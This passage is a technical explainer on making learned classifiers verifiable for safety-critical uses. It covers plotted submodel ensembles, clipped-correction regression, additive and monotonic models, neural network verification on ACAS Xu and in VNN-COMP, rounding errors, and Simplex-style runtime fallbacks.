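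The rule about the preferred class also holds only for the training data. Suppose a submodel fires whenever one signal exceeds its highest value in the 19 series without firing. Another such series from the same source has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding that value, and the airbag would then fire needlessly. Support vector machines leave a margin between the classes, so their risk is probably lower. According to Nusser's thesis, experts who find an undesired decision can also change the training parameters or select other submodels. After each change, they have to inspect the affected plots again.

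### What the ensemble costs in accuracy

Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann tested versions of their method for more than two classes on six data sets, in a paper for the proceedings of the *Workshop on Supervised and Unsupervised Ensemble Methods and their Applications*, edited by Okun and Valentini (2008). The table compares the version they considered a good compromise against an ordinary decision tree and a support vector machine that uses all the inputs.

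| Data set | Inputs | Submodels | Ensemble error | Support vector machine error | Decision tree error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters | 3 | 4 | 4.05% | 2.96% | 4.05% |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 2 | 6.37% | 3.04% | 6.37% |
| Wines | 13 | 4 | 4.20% | 0.19% | 2.75% |
| Skin diseases | 33 | 7 | 6.77% | 0.30% | 3.14% |
| Image segments | 18 | 11 | 3.83% | 1.12% | 11.02% |
| Patients after surgery | 7 | 4 | 25.13% | 23.23% | 73.67% |

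The ensemble made more errors than the support vector machine in every comparison, and more than 20 times as many on wines and skin diseases. On those two data sets, even the decision tree, which tests a single input at each step, did better than the ensemble. Two-input plots may therefore not be the best way for an engineer to get a readable model.

These errors are unreliable estimates for new cases, because the group trained each model on 90% of the data but computed its error on all of the data. If the support vector machine made no mistakes on its training wines, its error on new ones was 1.9%, ten times the published figure. The ensemble's error on new wines was probably at least 4.2%, since classifiers rarely do better on new data than on their training data. The gap would then be at least 2.3 percentage points. It could be larger, because the group chose settings to give the submodels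 smooth boundaries and reused them for the support vector machine, which might have done better with settings chosen for it.

With several classes, two submodels can assign the same input to different classes, for example "inflate to 70%" and "inflate fully". To resolve this, the group ranks the classes by how harmful it is to misclassify them and chooses the highest-ranked of the competing classes. *Verifiable Ensembles of Low-Dimensional Submodels for Multi-class Problems with Imbalanced Misclassification Costs* (Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann, 2009) develops this idea further. In the example of patients after surgery, the ranking permits sending someone to intensive care unnecessarily but forbids sending home a patient who needs intensive care. On all six data sets, the ensemble's rate of forbidden errors was within 0.07 percentage points of the support vector machine's. Using an ensemble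 that can be plotted therefore mainly added false alarms, which a hospital may be able to tolerate, depending on how many there are and the consequences of each one.

### An equation with a limited correction

In 2013 Otte, in *Learning Regression Models with Guaranteed Error Bounds*, proposed a design that gives up less accuracy. It predicts a number instead of a class and consists of two parts:

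f(x) = a(x) + clip(r(x), ±γ)

Here a(x) is an equation that experts can read and check, and r(x) is an opaque model that learns the equation's errors on the training data. The clip function limits the correction to between −γ and γ. If γ is 10 and the opaque model outputs a correction of +37, the system adds only 10. The prediction therefore never differs from the equation by more than γ, whatever the opaque model outputs.

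Otte tested the design on SARCOS, a benchmark in which a model predicts the torque at one joint of a robot arm from 21 inputs. He used 44,484 examples for training and a separate 4,449 for testing. A program searched for an equation that fits the data and found one with 11 terms that uses nine of the inputs. The opaque part was an approximation to a Gaussian process. In the table, a model that always predicted the average would have an error of 1. Otte assigned the readability ratings himself.

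| Model | Error on test data | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of rigid bodies | 0.104 | Very high |
| Linear model with all inputs | 0.075 | High |
| Learned equation alone | 0.062 | Very high |
| Tree with 35 linear models | 0.033 | Moderate |
| Equation with correction, γ = 5 | 0.0222 | High |
| Equation with correction, γ = 10 | 0.0132 | High |
| Equation with correction, γ = 15 | 0.0109 | Moderate |
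| Equation with unlimited correction | 0.0099 | None |
| Opaque model alone | 0.0111 | None |

The torques in the training data range from about −108 to 108, so a limit of 5 is tight. A correction limited to 5 still achieves 76% of the improvement of an unlimited correction, and one limited to 10 achieves 94%. This is probably because the equation needs only small corrections for most inputs. A tightly limited correction would help much less with an equation that is often badly wrong.

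Designers can turn the prediction into a decision by comparing it with a threshold t, for example so that the system shuts down when f(x) > t. If a(x) is greater than t + γ, then f(x) is at least a(x) − γ, which is above t. If a(x) is less than t − γ, then f(x) is below t. The equation alone therefore determines the decision except where |a(x) − t| ≤ γ, the only region where the opaque model can influence it.

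Suppose that the reactor's engineers predict the pressure one minute ahead with the equation a = P + (T − 150)/50, shut the reactor down above 10 bar and set γ to 0.5 bar. At 40 °C and 15 bar, the equation gives 12.8 bar, so the reactor shuts down whatever the opaque model has learned. At 185 °C and 9.5 bar, it gives 10.2 bar, so the opaque model decides. The points where the opaque model decides form a strip one bar high that covers 5% of the rectangle of possible readings. For the other 95%, the engineers can work out the decision from the equation alone.

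At 250 °C and 3 bar, however, the equation gives only 5 bar, so the reactor keeps running, although its specification requires a shutdown above 200 °C. Even an opaque model that had learned to detect this danger could raise the prediction to no more than 5.5 bar. The guarantee only limits how far the whole model can differ from the equation. If the equation is within ε of the true value, the whole model is within ε + γ, but an equation that is wrong by 40 leaves the whole model wrong by at least 40 − γ.

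So the safety of the design depends on the equation, and a readable equation can still be unreliable. The SARCOS equation contains the term −1.73x₈x₉, with inputs measured in standard deviations from their average. If both inputs were ten standard deviations above average, this term alone would contribute −173, far outside the range of recorded torques. An expert who reads the equation can find this problem and limit the inputs or the output. Otte calls a(x) "verified", but he selected the SARCOS equation for its low training error and doesn't describe a check by experts.

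The physics-based model also shows that an inaccurate model could pass such checks. It follows directly from mechanics, so it is probably the easiest to approve, but it had the largest error of all. Otte suggests that the arm violates some rigid-body assumptions because it is light and hydraulic.

*Interpretable semi-parametric regression models with defined error bounds* (Otte, 2014) describes an extended version in which the limit depends on the Gaussian process's own uncertainty, so the correction has more influence where that uncertainty is low. Otte also uses a Gaussian kernel, so the correction contributes only near training data. Because the uncertainty estimate can be wrong, he sets a fixed maximum for γ, which keeps the guarantee valid even then.

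### Models that add up graphs

Otte's design resembles an older family, additive models, which are also an ancestor of the Siemens ensemble. A classical additive model learns a separate function for each input and adds up the results:

score = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

The classifier picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. An expert can view each function as a graph. Additive models solve the earlier three-signal problem exactly, because the correct rule is a sum. But as Otte notes, classical additive models can't represent interactions, such as a pressure that is dangerous only when the coolant flow is low.

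Explainable boosting machines are a modern version that allows some interactions. The training algorithm takes the inputs in turn and fits a long series of tiny decision trees, each of which uses one input and corrects part of the remaining error. It then adds up all the trees for each input into one step-shaped graph. Afterwards it can add terms for a limited number of input pairs, and experts view these terms as coloured maps. The finished model is a set of lookup tables whose entries are added together.

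Suppose such a model for the reactor has α = −3. Its temperature graph contributes 0 below 190 °C and 2 above, and its pressure graph contributes 0 below 9 bar and 2 above. A positive score means "shut down". Normal readings score −3 and the recorded upsets score 1, so the model classifies every record correctly. The cold vessel at 40 °C and 15 bar scores −1, so the reactor keeps running. High pressure and high temperature always occurred together in the records, so the algorithm split their contribution to the score between the two graphs.

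An engineer can see this in the two graphs, because pressure never contributes more than 2, which isn't enough to outweigh −3. The engineer can edit the table to raise the contribution above 10 bar from 2 to 4. Since the temperature graph never falls below 0, the score above 10 bar is then at least 1 at any temperature. The same edit above 200 °C corrects the decision for hot vessels at low pressure. After both edits, the model still classifies every record correctly.

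The same reasoning works with more inputs. To show that a reading always leads to a shutdown, the engineer adds the lowest values of all the other graphs to its contribution and checks that the total is positive. This becomes harder as the number of graphs grows. With 30 graphs that can each subtract 1, a single reading needs a very large contribution to guarantee a shutdown, and most decisions depend on many graphs at once. An additive model therefore makes each contribution easy to see, but working out their combined effect can still require a computer.

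### Telling the model which way the risk runs

Experts often know something about the decision boundary without knowing exactly where it lies. For instance, they may know that higher pressure never makes a reactor safer. A monotonicity constraint builds this knowledge into the model by ensuring that an increase in a chosen input, here pressure, can never move the decision towards "keep running".

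If a classifier is monotonic in both temperature and pressure, a few of its decisions determine many others. If it shuts the reactor down at 0 °C and 10 bar, it must also do so at every higher pressure, whatever the temperature. If it shuts the reactor down at 200 °C and 0 bar, it must also do so at every higher temperature, whatever the pressure. And if it keeps the reactor running at 180 °C and 8 bar, it must also do so whenever both readings are lower. Engineers who have checked these three points know the decision in 91% of the rectangle, including the cold vessel, even if they cannot read the model.

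When a classifier has many inputs, each check determines its decision in a much smaller share of the input space. With two inputs, checking that the classifier shuts down at the midpoint of both ranges determines its decision in a quarter of the rectangle. With 30 inputs, the same check determines it in about a billionth of the input space. Constraints are still useful because they rule out whole classes of absurd behaviour, but experts can no longer learn nearly everything about the classifier's decisions from them.

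Designers can enforce monotonicity in several ways. In a lookup table or an additive model, they require each entry to be at least as high as the one before it. In a decision tree, the training algorithm can reject splits that go in the wrong direction. A neural network is monotonic if all its weights are non-negative and its units' outputs never decrease as their inputs rise. With ReLU units, however, the output of such a network can only become steeper as an input rises, so the network can't learn a risk that levels off.

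Certified monotonic networks avoid that restriction. The designers train an ordinary network with a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction, then have a solver search the whole permitted range of inputs for any that remain. If it finds one, they increase the penalty and train again. If it shows that there are none, the result is a machine-checked proof that the network is monotonic.

Designers can impose other shape constraints in the same way, such as requiring that the output never changes by more than a set amount per degree, or that an effect grows more and more slowly. If the constraint is true, it need not reduce accuracy and may improve it, because it removes candidates that fit the training data by accident. If it is false, the model will be wrong for some inputs. In some reactors, for example, a low temperature is dangerous because unreacted material accumulates and may later react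 all at once. A constraint that colder is always safer would build that hazard into the classifier, even though the proof of monotonicity would still be valid.

### Why images resist this approach

All of these methods need inputs that mean something on their own. An engineer knows what a pressure of 15 bar means but can learn almost nothing from the brightness of a single pixel. The same pixel may belong to a pedestrian in one image and to the road in the next, and moving the camera slightly changes thousands of pixels without changing the scene. Inspecting pairs of pixels doesn't help, because a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 50 million pairs, and no pair can show whether a person is present. Monotonicity doesn't help either, because a brighter pixel doesn't generally make a pedestrian more or less likely.

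The usual approach is to compute a few meaningful features first. Siemens Mobility's *Machine learning for safety related decisions in railway automation?* uses the example of a signal that is either red or green. It notes that images have many dimensions, but that extracting features can often reduce that number for simple decisions. It adds that textbook versions use only two dimensions because people can easily plot them.

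If the features are the amounts of red and green light in the image, an expert can inspect the whole decision, since counting coloured pixels is a simple calculation. But a red jacket beside the track would also count as red. To exclude it, the system has to find the signal in the image, and engineers normally use a neural network for that. The plot of red against green then shows only the last step of the decision. An expert could approve every point in the plot, and the train could still pass a red signal because the network had measured the colour of something else.

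## Can a neural network's decisions be proved for a whole region of inputs?

Nobody can draw the decision boundary of a neural network with thousands of inputs, so experts can't inspect it the way they inspect a submodel. A computer can still prove statements about such a network, and a single proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Formal verification means proving a statement of this form:

for every input x in the region R, the output f(x) has the property P.

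R and P form the specification. For the reactor, R could be every possible reading with a pressure above 10 bar, and P could be "the output is 'shut down'".

A verifier takes the network, the region R and the property P, and searches for a counterexample, which is an input in R whose output lacks P. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer. A verifier is sound if it never proves a false statement, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. Soundness matters more for safety, because an engineer can reject a network when the verifier gives no answer, but a false proof could lead them to accept an unsafe one.

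### Bounds on a tiny network

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how verifiers work. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 2 and that

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The simplest method, interval propagation, pushes the range of the input through the network one operation at a time:

1. Since x is in [0, 2], ReLU(x) is in [0, 2].
2. Since x − 1 is in [−1, 1], ReLU(x − 1) is in [0, 1].
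3. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, so y is in [−1, 2].

The true range of y is only [0, 1]. Up to x = 1, the second unit outputs zero, so y = x. Above x = 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The intervals are too wide because the method treats the two units as independent. y could reach −1 only if x were 0 in the first unit and 2 in the second.

Wide bounds are sound but may be too loose to be useful. The bounds here prove that y stays below 3, but they can't prove that it stays below 1.5, even though it does. To tighten them, a verifier can split the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, and keep formulas in x instead of plain numbers.

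| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | y from intervals | y from formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | [0, 1] | x, so [0, 1] |
| 1 to 2 | x | x − 1 | [0, 2] | x − (x − 1) = 1 |

Splitting alone leaves an upper bound of 2. The formulas, which researchers call symbolic bounds, remove the rest of the error because x cancels. Together, the two halves give exactly [0, 1].

Many current verifiers first try to manage without a split. On this range, ReLU(x − 1) never rises above the straight line x/2 and never falls below the line α(x − 1), for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines gives

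x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − α(x − 1)

The lower bound on y is therefore 0. The upper bound is 2 if α is 0 and 1 if α is 1. So a program that adjusts α to make the bound as tight as possible finds the exact range here without a split.

### Why exact proofs can take so long

In larger networks the straight lines usually leave some error, which builds up from layer to layer. If the bounds are too wide to prove P, an exact verifier has to branch. It picks a ReLU unit that could be on or off within R and treats the two cases separately. Once every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether P holds. But n undecided units can produce up to 2^n cases, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

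Many units never need a split. For example, a unit whose input stays between 3 and 7 is on throughout the region. Each split also narrows the bounds on other units, and the verifier can drop a whole branch as soon as rough bounds prove P there.

No known method avoids the explosion in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which puts it among a large class of problems for which nobody has found a generally fast algorithm. Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can check a clause:

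1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists doubt any program can do. This is a worst-case result, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

The size of the region also affects how long a proof takes, because more units can switch within a larger region. In one experiment, Katz and colleagues proved that a network's decision stays the same within a given distance of a chosen input. The proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and about four hours, roughly 2,400 times as long, for a distance of 0.1.

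### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

These experiments used ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft from the family of systems intended to follow TCAS. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB.

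Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks applies. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

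Engineers had previously assessed such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a neural network, because it can still make errors at inputs between the simulated points. Earlier verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It starts from values that may break the ReLU rule, such as a unit with input −2 and output 1, and repairs them one by one. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. On eight simple test problems, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

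The main properties were harder, as this selection shows.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time, without timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead, two versions: never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | 84 proofs | 11 hours |
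| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than the 2^300 cases. They were still slow, averaging more than two and a half hours per network.

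The counterexamples are at least as instructive as the proofs. The one in the last row is an input where the network's output differs from the lookup table's. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For the second row, the team concluded that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may advise an aircraft that is already turning to continue even when the intruder is far away. The team may well be right, but their conclusion means that the specification was wrong, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the specification was corrected or the standard was lowered.

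None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Proving that would also require a model of how both aircraft move after each advisory. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an existing analysis of the situations from which a collision cannot occur.

### What verifiers can do now

Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest. Its successors compete every year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams took part in 2025 and that the main track had 16 sets of problems, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 13 tools and 24 sets for 2026, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

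The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It runs on graphics processors and combines splitting with adjustable straight-line bounds like those in the small example.

Verification of ACAS Xu has become much faster. Three tools solved all 186 problems based on the properties that Katz and colleagues had used, within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. Part of the improvement comes from much faster hardware.

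| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |
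| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor indicator of how hard a verification problem is. VGGNet16 was the largest network, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and their proposers had removed the problems that a simple method could solve.

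The 93.8% figure depends on which problems people submit, so it is not the chance that a verifier will succeed on some other network. Almost a third of the problems came from one set of small text classifiers, which α,β-CROWN solved completely. It solved 90.9% of the rest. A deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which tries a standard search for counterexamples and then straight-line bounds without splitting, solved 46% of the whole track.

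Verifiers are software too, and they have faults. The organisers recorded at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers penalise a wrong answer 15 times as heavily as they reward a right one.

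A tool can report a false proof in the competition and still have a clean record, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They may notice the error only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some problem sets therefore have known answers or hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. This would help a great deal in a safety-related system, because a proof checker can be much simpler than the verifier and so easier to trust.

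### Writing rules for a whole region

A verifier can prove only properties that someone has specified. The reactor's properties are easy to specify. One proof for each of the two shutdown rules (above 200 °C and above 10 bar) and one for the normal patch would show that a network obeys the specification at every possible reading.

Those three proofs would establish the network's decision in about 75% of the rectangle. In the remaining quarter, where the specification accepts either decision, nobody would know which one the network makes. The network would meet the book chapter's requirement that decisions be correct, at least relative to this specification, but not the 2008 footnote's requirement that they be known. Correctness seems the better of the two requirements to meet.

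Engineers can use a verifier to map a network's decisions across nearly all of a rectangle of inputs. They divide the rectangle into cells, try to prove that the decision is the same throughout each cell, and subdivide the cells where the proof fails. Repeating this leaves only a thin strip around the decision boundary unproved. The method is practical with two input variables, but with 30 there are far too many cells.

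ACAS Xu suits verification because its few inputs have physical meanings. An expert can describe "an intruder directly ahead" as a range of angles and state what the network must not advise in that range. But the ten properties cover only parts of the input space.

Physical meaning helps even when there are many inputs. The networks for aircraft parts predict a component's remaining life from series of sensor readings. Some of their specifications require the predicted life to be in a given range when certain readings are in a given range. Others require the prediction to move in a certain direction when readings change. Several tools settled all 62 problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17.

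Proofs for an entire input space also exist, but mostly for small systems. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of networks that certify whether a controller can keep a machine within safe limits from a given starting state. The properties must hold for every state within stated bounds. Three tools solved all 12 problems, half of them with proofs. The networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, not many more inputs than the submodels that the Siemens group wanted experts to plot.

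### What robustness proofs leave open

For photographs, nobody can write down the region "all images that contain a pedestrian" as a set of pixel values. If someone could, there would be little need to learn the classifier from examples. Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image x₀ and a small distance ε, and require that

if no pixel value of x differs from that of x₀ by more than ε, then x gets the same class as x₀.

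Such a proof covers far more images than could ever be tested one by one. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 levels. If each value can change by up to two levels in either direction, the region around one photograph contains about 10^2147 images.

But there are about 10^7398 possible images of this size, so the region is only one part in 10^5251 of the input space. Proofs around a million photographs would still cover a negligible share. This count exaggerates the gap, since nearly all the other images are noise that no camera would record. A more serious problem is that the region also excludes useful new images. Another photograph of the same pedestrian, taken a second later from a slightly different position, will fall outside it because many pixels will differ by more than two levels.

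Regions based on physical changes can also be tiny. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a camera that moves or turns inside a room. Three tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

Making a classifier's decisions provable over larger regions reduces its accuracy. Researchers trained wide image classifiers specifically to make robustness proofs possible. One, meant for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, classified 85% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved its decision correct throughout the region for 60% of the images. The verifier ran out of time on another 14%, so the true figure may be higher. Another, meant for changes of up to 8/255, which people can barely see, classified 58% correctly and was proved correct throughout the region for 35%,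 with few timeouts. A developer of a braking system could hardly accept such a drop in accuracy in exchange for larger regions.

Local robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness. A classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" is robust at every input, but it never detects a pedestrian. If the network misclassifies x₀, a proof of robustness shows only that it makes the same mistake on all the neighbouring images. The decision should also change near a real boundary. If the true danger in the reactor starts at 200 °C, the classifier shouldn't give the same answer at 199 °C and 201 °C.

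Any classifier that uses more than one class has a boundary, and two inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close, so it makes no sense to require the class to stay the same within a distance δ of every input. Katz and colleagues instead defined a network as globally robust if, whenever two inputs differ by at most δ, each of its scores differs by at most ε. To prove this, a verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once over the whole input space, and in 2017 they managed it only for small networks.

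A more promising way to state rules about images is to put a second network in front of the classifier. In one problem set, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. An image generator turns the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings into the camera image. The verifier treats the generator and controller as a single network with four inputs, so engineers can write rules in metres and degrees. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, which may not include a puddle or an unfamiliar vehicle on a real taxiway. Somebody still has to show that the generator is realistic enough, which raises the testing problem again in another form.

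### Does the running program make the same decisions?

Suppose the specification is right and the verifier is sound. The proof usually concerns a mathematical function on real numbers, while the airbag or aircraft runs a program that rounds after almost every operation. With rounding, even the order of an addition matters. In the common 32-bit format, numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 has no effect:

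(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

If a classifier shuts the reactor down when this sum exceeds 0.5, its decision depends on the order in which it adds the three numbers. In a real network, changing the order normally makes a far smaller difference, but each layer adds up thousands of products, and some inputs lie so close to the decision boundary that a small difference can change the decision.

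A compiler may reorder a sum, or combine a multiplication and an addition so that the processor rounds once instead of twice. Parallel hardware divides a long sum among many units, and some programs add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. The same input can then produce slightly different scores on two runs, and near the decision boundary this may change the decision.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding errors can invalidate a proof in practice. A verifier had declared a network robust in regions around certain images, but programs running the network classified some images in those regions differently. Rounding errors also differed between implementations of the same network, so a result for one may not hold for another.

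These failures occur very close to the boundary, and Jia and Rinard were concerned with people who choose inputs deliberately. A reactor's sensor readings are not chosen that way, so the failures probably add little risk there compared with a wrong specification. But someone who claims to know the decision at every point cannot ignore these failures.

One remedy is to prove a margin. Suppose the verifier shows that the score for "shut down" exceeds the score for "keep running" by at least 0.01 throughout the region. If every computed score is within 0.001 of its exact value, the computed difference is at least 0.008, so the decision does not change. The 0.001 limit is hard to establish. Jia and Rinard warn that an improvised safety margin does not guarantee the decision, because the error can be much larger in some networks and the verifier makes rounding errors too. They recommend that verifiers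 calculate strict limits on rounding error and state which implementations their proofs cover.

The organisers of the 2026 competition faced the same problem, and checked counterexamples with one fixed version of one program on an ordinary processor. If a counterexample violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they accepted it but didn't let it refute another tool's proof. They concede that although this makes borderline results reproducible, the results still depend on the implementation.

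Another remedy is quantisation, which replaces the network's numbers with a small set of values, often whole numbers. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the computer's number format. But quantisation can change the network's decisions. Suppose a classifier multiplies the pressure by a weight of 0.74 and shuts the reactor down if the result exceeds 11. At 15 bar the result is 11.1, and the reactor shuts down. Rounding the weight to 0.7 lowers the result to 10.5, and the reactor keeps running. Engineers therefore have to verify the quantised network, because a proof about the original may not hold for it. Quantised networks can still be hard to verify. The traffic sign classifiers use mostly weights of +1 and −1, and no tool proved any property of them in 2026.

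Some engineers work on the program that runs the network. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for safety-critical systems, developed by researchers from ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse. The framework takes a detailed description of a trained network and generates a program in C, a language common in embedded systems. The generated code preserves the meaning of the trained model, and engineers can trace it back to the description. They can also determine its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to reach a decision. An airbag's control unit needs such a limit because a correct decision can still come too late. A later extension divides the work among several processor cores while keeping the timing predictable.

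A network can also be translated faithfully only if its original description is unambiguous. Developers often store trained networks in ONNX, a file format that many programs can read. If a format includes an operation that rounds to whole numbers but doesn't define the result for 2.5, a verifier might round it to 2 and the program in the aircraft might round it to 3. In *W03.3 SONNX*, a talk at the European electronics design conference DATE, Eric Jenn of the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry describes the limits of ONNX for certification. He discusses a stricter version for safety-related uses, and a working group has reported its first results.

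Specifications have been similarly imprecise. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of the competition's specification language had no well-defined syntax. Every team wrote its own program to read it, and the tools accepted slightly different versions of the language. The 2026 version has a formal grammar and shared software for reading it, so a verifier is less likely to prove something other than what the engineer wrote.

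## Can a system decline to decide on unfamiliar inputs?

Engineers need to know a learned model's decisions only for inputs on which they let it act. They can specify a region of inputs where the model may decide and send all other inputs to a simpler fallback. The classifier then has what statisticians call a reject option, meaning it can decline to decide instead of choosing a class.

Whether a system should decline to decide depends on how much harm the fallback does. If the model is wrong with probability p and an error does harm H, letting it decide does an average harm of pH. If the fallback does harm c, the system should decline whenever p > c/H. Suppose needlessly shutting down a reactor does 1 unit of harm and destroying its vessel does 10,000. The classifier should then keep the reactor running only if its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 10,000. But p is hard to estimate, because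 a neural network can output almost complete confidence on inputs far from its training data. The system therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on the model's own estimate.

For the reactor, engineers could let the learned classifier decide only within the two patches that contain records, and shut the reactor down everywhere else. They would then know the decision in 90.5% of the rectangle, including the cold vessel at 15 bar, without examining the classifier. Here the reject option meets most of the Siemens group's demand with very little effort, by giving every unfamiliar input the same known decision. This works because stopping this reactor is safe, though expensive.

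### A monitor, a fallback and a rule for switching

The best-known design of this kind for control systems is the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as an architecture for process control that was by then 20 years old. Engineers build such a system in four steps:

1. They state the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as "motorways, by day, in good weather".
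2. They add a runtime monitor, which reads the sensors and the command that the learned model proposes.
3. They build a fallback simple enough to verify, such as "brake to a stop".
4. They write a switching rule. The monitor passes on the model's command as long as the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards, and otherwise hands control to the fallback.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the unverified controller was a human. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a steep turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The standards organisation ASTM has a standard practice, F3269,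 for run time assurance in aircraft.

The switching rule has to act before the danger arrives. Hobbs and colleagues separate states in which nothing bad has happened yet from states in which the fallback can still prevent it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but no monitor can save it. If the brakes slow the car by a metres per second squared and the wall is d metres away, the highest safe speed is

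v = √(2ad)

With a = 8, this is 102 km/h at 50 metres and 46 km/h at 10 metres. The monitor must switch to braking before the car exceeds that speed, with some allowance for the time between checks.

Sometimes no safe switching point exists. Suppose the reactor's vessel can withstand 18 bar, the monitor reads the pressure once a second, and an emergency shutdown takes four seconds to stop a rise. If the pressure can climb by at most 0.5 bar per second, it can gain up to 2.5 bar in those five seconds, so the monitor has to switch by 15.5 bar. If it can climb by 4 bar per second, it can gain up to 20 bar, and engineers could not safely leave a learned controller in charge at any pressure.

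### Which guarantee survives an arbitrary model?

The attraction of Simplex is that its safety proof makes no assumption about the learned model. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, give a recent version for driverless cars, which rests on three assumptions:

- Whenever the monitor approves an action, that action really is safe.
- The car starts in a set of states from which the fallback always has a safe action, and that action leads to another state in the set.
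- The safety software is working under the conditions for which engineers established the other two assumptions.

The system carries out the model's original or revised action only if the monitor approves it, and otherwise uses the fallback. Approved actions are safe by the first assumption and fallback actions are safe by the second, so the system acts safely even if the model outputs random numbers.

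As stated, the theorem covers one action at a time. For the guarantee to last, "safe" must also mean that the action leaves the car in a state from which the fallback still works. Otherwise the monitor could approve an acceleration that does no harm now but makes a collision unavoidable a second later. Hobbs and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a safe set.

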